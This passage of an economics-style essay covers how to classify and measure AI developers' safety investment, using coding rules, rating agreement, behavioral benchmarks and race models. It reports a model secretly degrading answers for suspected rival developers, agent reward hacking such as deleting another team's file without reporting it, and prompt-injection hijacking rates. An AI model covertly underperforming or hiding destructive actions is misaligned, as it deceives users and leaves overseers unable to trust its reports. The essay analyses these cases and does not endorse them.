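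Lieber seems right that researchers can't classify technologies by type, and Blagden seems right that they can still judge a technology in a particular setting. This suggests classifying AI developers' work by project, based on each project's purpose and use, instead of by technique.

### Six kinds of work at an AI developer

A usable rule for what counts as safety investment can't mention profit or sales, because it would then settle whether safety pays before anyone has collected data. One such rule counts only what a developer would not have paid for on commercial grounds. This fits the intuition that real safety requires sacrifice, but it excludes everything profitable, so safety could never be found to pay. Another rule counts whatever reassures customers, which makes a commercial benefit part of the definition. Both rules produce the kind of tautology that Levy found in the military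 debate.

It is better to classify a project by what it does. A project counts as safety if it makes a model of a given ability less likely to cause harm, and as capability if it lets the model do more or lets the developer build it sooner. Many projects do both, so coders need a third category. The codes below apply this rule to six common kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Contribution to safety | Contribution to capability or competition | Code |
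| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human feedback: people rate answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer | Fewer harmful answers | Better at following instructions | Both |
| Interpretability: studying how a model works internally | May reveal deception or hidden aims | May suggest better designs | Safety, or both if engineers use the findings |
| Monitoring: checking what users and models do | Catches misuse and dangerous actions | Catches ordinary errors | Both |
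| Information security | Keeps models away from criminals | Keeps secrets away from rivals | Both |
| Red-teaming: attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses | Finds ways to misuse it | Finds failures that annoy customers | Depends on the failures sought |
| Refusal training: teaching a model to turn down some requests | Less help for people planning harm | Usually none | Usually safety |

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of work that serves both safety and commercial purposes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Even a developer with no interest in safety would pay for this training to get answers that people prefer.

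Interpretability looks more like pure safety research, but its findings can also help people build new kinds of models. When Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) designed a new kind of language model in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, they used small test tasks that drew on interpretability research from Anthropic. A coder who classified that research when Anthropic published it could not have known this. Codes can therefore go out of date, so it helps to record the date of each one.

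Even a refusal is hard to classify as safety investment when it denies help to a developer's rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that the model would deliberately give worse answers, without telling the user, if it judged that someone was using it to develop a competing frontier system. Researchers found the description of the safeguard within hours. About a day later Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologized for the balance it had struck, but kept the restriction.

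Anthropic listed this as a safeguard, though a competitor would probably call it sabotage. Anthropic has long argued that it would rather lead the field than let companies it trusts less do so, so it might sincerely see slowing a rival as a safety measure. Under the rule above, however, the measure counts as safety only if it makes harm from Fable less likely, and there is little reason to think it does. Coders who relied on Anthropic's label would have misclassified it.

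Projects that serve both safety and capability make total safety spending hard to calculate. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on work that serves only safety, $300 million on work that serves both purposes, and $1.6 billion on work that serves only capability. Its safety share is 5 percent if the mixed work doesn't count and 20 percent if it does. Reporting both figures is more honest than counting an arbitrary fraction of the mixed work as safety.

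The choice of definition also affects the measured payoff. If training on human feedback attracts customers by making a model more helpful, a broad definition counts revenue from capability as a return on safety. A narrow definition leaves out any customers who came because the same training made the model less likely to give harmful answers. A study that finds a payoff under the broad definition should therefore check whether the result holds under the narrow one.

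### Two coders and twenty projects

The usual way to test a coding rule is to give the same cases to two people and compare their answers. Suppose two coders sort 20 projects into safety and capability, with no category for both:

| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: capability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: safety | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Coder A: capability | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

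They agree on 14 of the 20 projects, or 70 percent. But two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Each coder says "safety" 45 percent of the time and "capability" 55 percent of the time. If they picked at random in those proportions, both would say "safety" for about 20 percent of projects (0.45 × 0.45) and both would say "capability" for about 30 percent (0.55 × 0.55), so they would agree on 50.5 percent by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, is the share of the possible improvement over luck that the coders achieved:

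κ = (0.70 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.39 is "fair", but that label is generous when a claim about an industry might depend on the figure.

Both coders would also report that 9 of the 20 projects were safety projects. A reader who saw only these totals would think the coders agreed completely, although they disagreed about six projects. The disagreement becomes visible in spending totals when the projects differ in cost. Suppose the three projects that only coder A calls safety cost $20 million each, the three that only coder B calls safety cost $2 million each, and the rest cost $5 million each. Coder A then finds $90 million of safety spending in a budget of $136 million, or 66 percent. Coder B finds $36 million, or 26 percent.

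The six disputed projects are the most useful result of the exercise. If most of them involve human feedback or security, the coders probably need the third category. They can then revise the rule and test it on new projects, because a retest on the same 20 would mostly show that they remember their discussion.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A researcher might skip classifying projects and count whatever raises a model's safety score as safety investment. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) showed the danger of this in *Safetywashing*. They used a statistical method to combine dozens of language models' results on common capability tests, such as questions about mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each model. They then checked how closely the models' results on various safety tests followed that score.

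Scores on many of the safety tests, including those for truthfulness and moral knowledge, correlated strongly with models' general capability. One reason is that a question about a popular misconception partly tests factual knowledge, so a model that knows more will look more honest. Other tests showed no strong link, and more capable models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge. "Safetywashing" means presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

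Using a truthfulness score to measure safety could easily mislead a study of competitive payoff. If a developer trains a larger model, its truthfulness score and sales may both go up. A researcher would then conclude that safety attracted the customers, when they may have just wanted a better model.

The tests still have some value despite the correlation. A doctor who uses a model that makes fewer factual errors is safer in one respect, whatever caused the improvement. The developers with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, which would produce some correlation even if the tests measured exactly what they should. Ren and colleagues recommend focusing on safety goals that don't improve automatically with capability, which is still good advice for measurement. A researcher can follow it by comparing models of similar capability, or by subtracting the part of each safety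 score that capability predicts.

### Inputs

A coder can measure safety investment by what a developer spends, what it promises, or how its models behave. Spending is the closest to the *s* in the payoff formula but the hardest to observe. No frontier developer seems to regularly publish an audited figure for safety spending. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs, but not how much went to safety.

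Developers sometimes announce how much they will devote to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, that amount would have become a small share of its computing power as the company grew. An announced percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the total it refers to, the period it covers, and some evidence that the company delivered it.

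### Policies

Published policies are much easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has independent experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index. They look at areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling more powerful systems. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, focuses on how well companies identify and manage risks.

A policy score can change while the company's spending and its models stay the same. In October 2024 Anthropic revised its safety policy, replacing some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. Within a week, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved it from "moderate" to "weak". By October 2025 the score had fallen to 1.7. A looser policy may well be a bad sign, since it gives outsiders less to hold the company to. But a researcher who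 used the score to measure spending would record a drop in safety investment that week, even though Anthropic may not have reassigned any staff.

Policies can also overstate investment, because a company can write a good one without spending what it takes to follow it. Policy scores are best for studying the payoff of commitments, such as whether a firm promise wins contracts. They are a poor substitute for budget data.

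### Behavior

Tests of finished models don't depend on what developers disclose or promise. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan on December 1, 2026, publicly records how models behave on 17 safety tests. Gray Swan's staff write the tests and keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

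*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case. Someone asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The differences between models are large. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates are imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact rank means little, but it almost certainly cheats less often than Grok 4.7.

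The order changes when Gray Swan tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to take control of the agent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hijacking rates, at 2.3 and 2.5 percent, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3 percent.

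These later results offer a rough check on Ren and colleagues' finding. If both tests measured only general capability, they would rank the models in about the same order. They don't, so at least one of them measures something else. This check is weaker than the original, which had a separate measure of capability, and it doesn't show that developers spent money to produce the difference. Google might have worked harder on prompt injection or found a cheap solution. A behavioral score, such as a low cheating rate, doesn't show what the result cost, so nobody can use it to calculate the return on a dollar of safety spending without also knowing the budget.

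Behavioral tests need coding rules too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes beyond the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal. If nobody had told an agent which files were off limits, deleting another team's file might be cheating by Gray Swan's definition but not by the institute's. The institute uses another AI model to detect cheating and warns that this model may miss some cases, so the institute's rates are lower limits.

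Gray Swan's independence is also open to question because it sells private tests to AI developers. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that it has favored its clients. Still, the private sales are a reason to have a second group repeat the results.

### What METR could see

An outsider might do better with access to a developer's private evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or acting on aims that the developer did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from their testers, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm.

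METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

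For classifying safety investment, the reason a model is judged low-risk matters more than the judgment itself. A weak model with no safeguards could also pose little risk of catastrophe. A researcher who treated low risk as a sign of heavy safety investment would credit Anthropic for its models' limited capabilities, and would have to withdraw that credit when the next model became more capable, even if the company had spent more on safety in the meantime.

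During the review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A coder who had only the published report would have scored the monitoring too high.

METR's review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. Still, if developers can block reviews, the public may see a favorable selection of them, and outsiders cannot count the ones that never appear.

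Anthropic gave METR more access for a second review, which covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data as well as the unredacted report. Anthropic could still remove private information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether any finding depended on what was missing. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. It also thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

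Developers are hard to compare when reviewers have more access to some than to others. A company that opens its files lets reviewers find faults that a more secretive rival can hide, so it may score worse despite doing more on safety. Researchers comparing developers have to use evidence available for all of them, or at least record how much each one let reviewers see.

### How far the raters agree

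In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both published scores for the same five US developers. The scores are too old to describe the companies today, but they show how much two raters can differ on the same companies at the same time.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
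| Meta | D | 22% |

SaferAI and the institute both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They disagreed most about Meta, which SaferAI ranked third and the institute ranked last, just behind xAI. The rank correlation is 0.7, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. But with only five companies, two random rankings would agree at least this well about 12 percent of the time. Gray Swan's cheating test put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and both ahead of Google and xAI, although it measured something quite different and took place well over a year later.

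Corporate sustainability ratings suggest how much disagreement to expect over what counts as safety investment. These ratings, which many investment funds use, score companies on their environmental and social record and on how well they are run. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found that the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation above 0.9. Credit raters all try to predict whether a borrower will fail to repay, and they eventually find out whether they were right. Nobody has an equivalent check for sustainability or, so far, for AI safety.

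Berg and colleagues also traced the sources of the disagreement. Differences in measurement, where agencies used different indicators for the same thing, explained 56 percent of it. Differences in scope, where one agency included a topic that another left out, explained 38 percent, and different weights only 6 percent. If the same holds for AI, raters would reduce their disagreement more by agreeing on how to measure security or governance, for instance by adopting the same definition of cheating, than by arguing about how much weight to give each, which would make little difference.

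Disagreement on this scale would distort any study of whether safety pays. If two raters try to measure the same quality and their errors are independent and equally large, a correlation of 0.54 between their scores means that only 54 percent of the variation in each score reflects real differences between companies. If one more point of true safety brought in $10 million of sales, a researcher using one rater's scores would, on average, estimate about $5.4 million. Averaging several raters' scores would reduce the error. But if the raters disagree because they measure different things, such as promises and behavior, the average describes neither, and the researcher should run the study separately with each score.

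## Working out what theory predicts

Even with reliable safety scores, a researcher would have to decide what else to record. A developer's lead, the number of its rivals, its legal liability and its customers' knowledge could all affect whether safety pays, and nobody has time to measure everything. Formal models can narrow the list. They describe competition between developers in a few equations, from which researchers can derive what each developer would do if it acted in its own interest. The models show which quantities determine whether the next dollar earns more in safety or in capability, though they can't establish that safety pays in the real market.

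### A race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

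If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a loser gets nothing. After a disaster everyone gets 0. If the winner's safety is s, a team can therefore expect

s if it wins, and s(1 − e) if it loses.

Suppose Alder, with capability 0.8, is racing Birch, with capability 0.5. Each knows the other's capability, and e is 0.5. If Alder chooses safety s, Birch can still win by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3. Birch's expected payoff would be almost s − 0.3, compared with 0.5s if it lets Alder win. Birch does better by undercutting Alder only when s is above 0.6, so Alder chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If Alder chose 0.7, Birch could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and Alder's expected payoff would fall from 0.6 to about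 0.2.

In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. More safety raises Alder's payoff up to that level, because a disaster Alder caused would harm Alder too, but any more would lose it the race. If a loser got nothing, Alder would choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent.

The danger also depends on how many teams are racing. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and losers get nothing, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead, precautions matter less to the outcome, and the chance of disaster with two teams falls to about 23 percent. Surprisingly, teams in *Racing to the precipice* also become more dangerous when they know more about each other, because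 a team that knows it is barely ahead has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay there.

To apply this model, a researcher would need to know the size of the leader's lead and how much of it each precaution uses up. The result also depends on who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that the model assumes a disaster affects all the firms equally, but many real failures hurt some firms more than others. If Alder's AI system leaked hospital records, Birch would probably gain customers. The model leaves out the competitive reason this would give Alder to prevent the leak.

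### Customers, courts and regulators

AI developers might compete indefinitely to stay ahead instead of racing to build one decisive system, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Being first might not even be an advantage, because a company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the regulations to become clear. If being first is worth little, a developer loses little by taking time over safety.

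Askell and colleagues described three ordinary reasons for a company to make its products safe. Customers may refuse to buy a dangerous product or pay less for it, courts may make the company compensate people it harms, and regulators may fine it or restrict what it sells. In a well-functioning market with perfect information, these pressures would lead the company to invest as much in safety as society would want.

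They expected all three to be weaker for AI than in most industries. Pressure from customers works only if the company and its buyers both know how safe the product is, and the buyers care. Few buyers can inspect a complex AI model, so a company that makes its model safer may not be able to charge more for it. Buyers' knowledge therefore needs to be measured separately from their preferences. A survey that gave people an accurate description of each product would show how much they value safety, but it would overstate what a developer earns from safety that buyers can't see.

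The paper predates the mass market for chatbots, so there were no sales to examine. Askell and colleagues deliberately considered pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage and companies care mostly about profit. They did not find the assumption about profit plausible, but they used it because people's other motives usually favor caution, so a company that only wants profit is close to the worst case.

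### Harm to outsiders

An unsafe product can harm people who aren't its customers. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

The social payoff of safety includes externalities, but the competitive payoff does not. Suppose a $10 million test reduces the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point, and the accident would do $100 billion of harm. The test prevents $100 million of expected harm. If the developer could lose at most $5 billion in the accident, the test saves it at most $5 million in expected losses. After the cost of the test, the developer is at least $5 million worse off on average, while society as a whole is $90 million better off.

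Developers don't receive all the benefits of their products either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out when a developer without rivals would release a new AI system at the right time for society. Its interests match society's if

(harm it doesn't pay for) ÷ (harm it pays for) = (customers' benefit) ÷ (its profit).

If an unsafe system would do $10 billion of harm, with the developer paying $2 billion and others bearing the remaining $8 billion, the first ratio is 4. If a safe system would earn the developer $1 billion and be worth another $4 billion to its customers, the second ratio is also 4. The developer then counts a fifth of both the harm and the benefit, so it makes the right decision. If customers gained only $2 billion, the developer would count a third of the benefit but still only a fifth of the harm, and it would release the system too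 readily.

Competition can make developers release too early even when the ratios match. In the full model, two developers each either release now or run more tests and release later. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, and if one system is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. When the danger is fairly low, both may release too soon. When it is higher, they may instead wait too long, because each would rather learn from what happens to the other. When the danger is high enough, neither releases early, whether or not they compete.

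So a cautious developer could benefit by letting a rival take the risk of finding out whether the technology works. A researcher who saw cautious developers doing well might credit their safety work, when they had mainly benefited from a rival's experiment. To separate the two effects, the researcher would need to know how large the first mover's advantage is and how similar the developers' systems are.

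### A provider and its business customers

Frontier developers sell much of their AI to other businesses, which build products with it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling access to several competing firms. For example, travel agencies might use the provider's AI to answer customers' questions, and it might give a customer bad legal advice about a canceled booking. This would damage the agency's reputation but not directly harm the provider's.

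The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. A firm's cost of producing one unit is

c = a + b/nᵝ

where n is the amount of useful safety data behind its model, b is how much accidents would cost it with only one unit of that data, and β is how quickly more data prevents them. The remaining cost, a, is what the firm would pay even with perfect training.

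The provider profits from safety because a safer model is worth more to the firms, so they can pay a higher fee. But bargaining gives the provider only part of that extra value. If it gets half under a subscription fee, and the usefulness of its data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount, it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximize the whole industry's profit. With fees per unit of text, it would collect even less.

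Underinvestment by the provider doesn't necessarily make the final products less safe. In the same example, the firms do some safety training themselves, and Tsoy's formulas imply that they make up the whole difference. Society then gets the same safety at a higher cost, because many firms separately pay for work that the provider could have done once. The final products become safer only if the provider does more than the firms would have wanted to do themselves. A measurement that records only the provider's spending could therefore miss most of the safety work.

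Tsoy also found that competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also reduces the firms' profits and so what they stand to gain from lower costs.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to frontier developers. It excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that more training data can steadily reduce. It also assumes that more safety data never makes the AI less useful, on the grounds that developers can find the best balance between safety and usefulness and use extra data to get closer to it. The model therefore can't predict a loss from customers who leave because the AI refuses too many requests. If such losses are large, the provider's real payoff will be lower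 than Tsoy's model predicts.

The model also has only one provider. Tsoy argues that adding others would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, as long as the firms find it costly to switch. The argument may therefore not apply to developers whose customers can switch easily.

If a law moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider charges a higher fee and nobody invests more in safety. New liability increases investment when safety training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may reduce investment by making the business less profitable.

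This differs from the race models mostly because of who bears the harm. An agency whose chatbot misleads travelers pays for the mistake, while a catastrophe hurts everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) divides the risks similarly. It predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable safety investment against many types of accident, but argues that frontier developers neglect the research needed to prevent catastrophes.

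### Computing power and the number of rivals

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled how the price of computing power affects safety when developers divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that when developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if performance scales faster with computing power than safety does.

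A higher price for computing power does more to limit whichever of performance and safety grows faster with it. For example, if ten times as much computing power made a model four times as capable but only twice as safe, a higher price would limit performance more. The finding concerns the chance of a disaster rather than profit, but the two scaling rates also matter for the competitive payoff because they determine how much safety or performance a dollar buys. Researchers have closely studied how performance scales, but it is harder to establish how safety scales, partly because many safety scores rise with general capability, as Ren and colleagues showed.

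Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) added the number of developers as a factor in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people can. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

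When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that someone else caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it reduces the danger when the number of firms is below the same critical number and increases it when the number is above. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can make development safer when there are few firms because each can then invest more in both safety and speed. A finding that well-funded developers are safer in an industry of three firms could therefore fail to hold in an industry of ten.

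In the model, firms may also have a reason to promise caution. If one firm credibly commits to more safety, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly drop its promise.

Economists don't agree that more rivals always mean more danger. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that additional players reduce recklessness, and that the main danger comes from having at least two competitors. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the difference probably comes from the details of the models rather than the economist's general outlook. Counting the developers therefore won't settle whether competition reduces the payoff from investing in safety.

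### Slowing down under a shared danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models precaution as slower development. Two developers choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed, whatever the developers do. Only when the leading AI exceeds what that research and those institutions can handle could a disaster end both developers' profits forever.

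A developer's profit before any disaster is

e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress at full speed raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's lowers it at the rate β. In the simplest version, the danger beyond the safe level is a constant rate, λ. If each developer's choice depends only on the current situation, there are three possible outcomes:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the developers race.
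- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the safe pace.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, an endless race is no longer an equilibrium, and keeping to the safe pace is.

A developer that slows to the safe pace alone reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is the higher cutoff. If its rival slows down too, the developer gets back (1 − g)β, because the rival takes its business less quickly. The remaining loss is the lower cutoff. In an example with invented numbers, a developer's own progress raises its profit by 12 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 8 percent, and safety improves half as fast as AI can. The cutoffs are then 2 and 6 percent a year.

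When the danger is 4 percent a year, slowing down makes money if the rival will respond by slowing down too, but loses money if the rival will race regardless. The customers, costs and risks are the same in both cases, so even perfect data on them would not show whether slowing down makes or loses money. The researcher would also need evidence of what each developer expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder in this model, where new AI systems can stay hidden inside a company for a while before they earn money, create danger and become visible to its rival. When the developers in the example discount future profits at 10 percent a year and the danger is 2.5 percent, they can keep to the safe pace only if systems stay hidden for less than about 1.6 years. At a danger of 4 percent, the limit rises to about 7.8 years because the greater danger makes racing less attractive. Above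 6 percent, the developers can cooperate however long systems stay hidden.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterward. Knowing that a rival is close therefore only encourages them to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can respond, so each has a reason to behave well if the other is watching. Whether openness helps developers benefit from investing in safety thus depends partly on whether they have time to react.

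The model omits harm to the public, which would make restraint more attractive if the developers had to pay for it. It also treats safety progress as happening by itself, so it can estimate the payoff of going slower but not of hiring more safety researchers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the shared danger. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision, so the fear of coming second drives the race.

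### Gan's calibrated race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies a race among three developers. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, while going slower usually gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

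Gan worked out how much safety a month's delay has to bring before a developer will accept it. The required reduction in the total risk is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the requirement is about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the pace for all three, they would together accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

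Two things explain the difference. Each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which adds 0.5 points. The chance to take the prize from rivals adds the other 7.5 points. A common rule removes both effects.

| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer slows to the common rule's pace | Not given | 57% |
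| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

When one developer slows down alone, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. This gives the world about a quarter of the safety that the common rule would. If every developer must raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the developers race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent.

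Gan applied the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In the model, the accord can reduce the danger somewhat but doesn't slow the race.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not observations. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the size of the prize. To set κ, Gan assumed that racing developers would use half their computing power for capability research, then chose the value that would make this the best choice for each of them. If real developers raced because they had misjudged the market, someone using this method would wrongly conclude that a head start was very valuable. Inferring the payoff of safety from how much companies spend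 on it has the same weakness.

The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, so no buyer can reward a careful developer. This makes caution look like a greater disadvantage than it would in a model with customers. Gan tested several other assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a developer accepts a month's delay for a reduction of 1.7 percent, which is still about seven times the figure under a common rule. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. But if the race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ can explain why developers would use half their computing power for research.

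### Which quantities to measure

The models mostly differ on the sign of the payoff because they are built on different assumptions about who suffers from an accident, what rivals do next and whether buyers can reward safety.

| Model | Main assumptions | Predicted payoff of more safety | Deciding quantities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | One prize; safety slows a team; disaster ruins everyone | Positive for the leader up to a limit, then negative | The lead; how much teams mind losing |
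| Askell and colleagues | Companies mainly seek profit; being first has some value | Positive if buyers, courts or regulators reward it enough | Buyers' knowledge; liability; value of being first |
| Jensen and colleagues | Developers divide spending between safety and performance | No single sign | How fast safety and performance scale |
| Choi and colleagues | Two developers choose when to release similar systems | Waiting can pay or cost | First-mover advantage; similarity of systems; danger |
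| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide resources between speed and safety | Often negative alone; a credible commitment can pay | Number of firms; resources per firm |
| Tsoy | One provider; no catastrophes; safety data never reduces usefulness | Positive at first, but less than the industry's gain | Provider's share of the gain; cost of accidents |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two developers; disaster ends both their profits | Slowing down costs at low danger and pays at high danger | Danger; effect of progress on own and rival's profit |
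| Gan | Three developers; fixed safety effort; no customer revenue | Slowing down alone costs, unless each month removes a lot of danger | Value of a head start; size of the prize; danger |

Few of these quantities have estimates based on data from frontier developers. Anyone can count the developers, but it isn't always clear which are close enough to the frontier to matter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That estimate is an informed judgment, and using it in a race model would also require knowing how many months each precaution takes.

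The productivity of safety research is even less certain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates upper and lower bounds, rather than a single figure, for how productive the research would have to be for developers to keep both the danger and the delay within set limits. This is a sensible way to use a model when a key input is unknown, because the exact value isn't needed if all the plausible values give the same sign.

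The effects of progress on profit look easier to estimate. When a developer releases a better model, its sales and its rivals' sales over the following months provide information about α and β. Researchers could use contracts to estimate how much of a safer model's value its provider keeps, and records of claims to estimate what ordinary accidents cost. This information exists, but most of it is private.

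The chance of a catastrophe, by contrast, can't be estimated from sales records. Gan cites forecasts including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers, a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and an estimate of 75 percent for a fast takeoff with almost no safety effort. These forecasts cover different events and periods, so they can't simply be averaged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that range could easily include values of λ at which slowing down costs a developer money and others at which it is profitable. Researchers can therefore hope to measure the payoff of preventing ordinary accidents well before that of preventing catastrophes.

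## Measuring what safety costs in performance, usability and time

A safety precaution can make a model perform worse, obstruct customers who mean no harm, or delay a release. Researchers have measured the loss in performance most carefully, but mostly on models far smaller than the ones frontier developers sell.

### The alignment tax

The usual measure of lost performance is the alignment tax, also called the safety tax:

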